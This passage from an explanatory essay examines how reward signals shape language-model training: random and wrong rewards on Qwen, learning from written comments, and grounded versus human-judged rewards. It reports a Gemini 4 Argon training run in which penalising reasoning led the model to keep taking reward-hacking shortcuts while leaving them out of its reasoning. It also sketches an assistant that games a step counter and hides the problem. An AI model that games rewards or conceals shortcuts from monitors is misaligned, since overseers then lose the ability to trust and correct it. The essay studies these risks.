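| The correct answer | 29.1 |
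| The model's majority answer, fixed before training | 27.1 |
| The model's majority answer, only on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss lacks both links, because nothing the model writes can affect it and it is unrelated to the right answer. Yet the model gained almost three-quarters as much from the coin toss as from correct marks.

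The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, a math competition held after the models' training data ended, weak and false rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct marks had a clear advantage.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. It used code in 65 percent of its responses before training and in more than 90 percent afterwards, even with false rewards. Responses with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. But using code more often can explain only about half of the improvement. If the model had used code every time, and those responses had stayed as accurate as before, its accuracy would have reached 60.9 percent, but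 it reached 70.8 percent with the coin toss.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits. GRPO, the training method, stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved too far from its old value, typically by 20 percent. If a token starts at a probability of 0.9, random rewards can push it down only to 0.72, but they can push it all the way up to 1, because a 20 percent rise would take it to 1.08. A token that starts at 0.01 is limited in both directions, at 0.008 and 0.012. Random rewards therefore favour what the model already does often.

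*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that Qwen had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, gives the main evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60 percent in 54.6 percent of cases, while Llama could do so in 3.8 percent. On a test that the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the official prompt format lowered the Qwen base models' scores, so some of the improvement may just be regaining those lost points.

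Others think the strength of the starting model matters most, because the bias from GRPO's limit is too small and random rewards have also helped models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that training with this limit and random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's responses are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction could bring out useful behaviour, which some random updates then strengthened.

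*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and limits. However, all of these explanations place the useful information in the model, its prompt or the training method. None of them implies that the coin toss shows the model which answer is right.

The reward for wrong answers needs a different explanation because it does depend on the model's responses. A response that reaches a common wrong answer may be well organised and contain only one mistake. Rewarding it would reinforce the mistake along with many good habits, but the good habits are more likely to carry over to other problems.

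### A penalty on the wrong thing

An external mark can also be accurate about one thing but teach another. A passage from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning, where it discussed its plans before acting.

Words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with it became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

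If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because the quoted figures don't include how many the model took in the comparison run. Google also based the estimate on one small run that was not part of any released model.

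The post robot's manager could make the same mistake by deducting points whenever the robot reports using the stairs. The robot can avoid the penalty by staying off the stairs or by leaving them out of its report, and leaving them out is easier if the stairs save time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. This way, the monitors can still reveal a shortcut that the main reward has missed.

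### Marks in words

A written comment can give a learner more information than a score without revealing the whole answer. For example, "You forgot to carry the 1" identifies the error, while a learner told only "wrong" would have to check every step.

Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on comments from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama answered a question, received a comment, and tried again. They wanted it to do better on its first attempt later, when it would have no comments.

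Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts taught Llama to use a comment, but didn't reliably teach it to do without one. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth, its first-attempt accuracy was 35.2 percent, compared with 37.3 percent for training on single attempts with no comments.

The researchers therefore tried two other methods. One trains the model to give its revised answer on the first try, without the comment. The other trains it to predict the comment as well.

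| First-attempt accuracy (%) | Before training | Pass or fail only | Learning from revised answers | Learning to predict comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024, after training on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The advantage was large on puzzles, where the test resembled the training, and small in maths. Three percentage points on AIME 2024 is about one of its 30 problems.

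GRPO compares a model's answers with each other, so if all eight of its revised answers were correct, each would get a credit of 0. To let the model learn from these revisions, Song and colleagues compared them with the average *first* attempt instead. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, each correct revision gets a credit of 0.75, and the model continues to learn until its first attempts are as good as its revisions.

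In a test of whether the content of the comments mattered, learning from revised answers worked much less well when a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct replaced the comments. But the commenting model was almost 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the improvement may have come from knowledge the larger model passed on in its comments. The method would be harder to use with a learner that is already better than its critic.

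Comments can also give away too much. In *LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model was given the correct answer to a problem while it practised that problem. Its training accuracy rose sharply, but it did no better on tests than a model trained with GRPO, because it had learned to copy the answers.

The model then criticised its earlier attempts without seeing the answer and used those comments to guide new attempts, while an external score still determined which responses were reinforced. Average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 42.8 to 44.3 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 62.3 to 64.0 percent for one with 14 billion.

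### Judging an action or measuring its results

Most of these marks come from people or from answers people wrote down. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should rely much more on the results of their actions. Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton developed temporal-difference learning.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" objects to human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover better strategies that the expert underrates. The paper prefers *grounded* rewards, which measure effects in the world. A fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor from exam results. A need-based reward is also grounded, because it depends on what a meal does to the body.

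Silver and Sutton still give people a role. They count a person's opinion of a cake as grounded feedback if the person has eaten it, but not if the person is judging only the recipe. They also propose letting users set the goal and report how satisfied they are, so that the system can adjust which measurements it rewards. A little human feedback could then guide much more learning from measurements.

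The best argument for prejudgement is that some results come too late or do too much harm. If a health assistant suggests a dangerous diet, a doctor can reject it in a minute, while a grounded reward signals the danger only after someone becomes ill. A treatment meant to prevent heart disease may take ten years to show whether it worked. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world trials take time, and think this may limit how fast AI can advance.

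Measurements can also fail to capture what people want. An assistant rewarded for its user's daily step count could earn a high reward by persuading the user to attach the step counter to a dog. User feedback would correct this only if the user objected. Even then, the assistant might learn to hide the problem, as Google's model learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning because of the misplaced penalty.

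An external mark is better when a mistake could kill someone, because a person has to judge the action before the agent tries it, even if that sometimes means rejecting a good idea. If a mistake does little harm and its effects appear quickly, as when the post robot tries a new corridor, the agent learns better from measured results, which can show that the expert was wrong.
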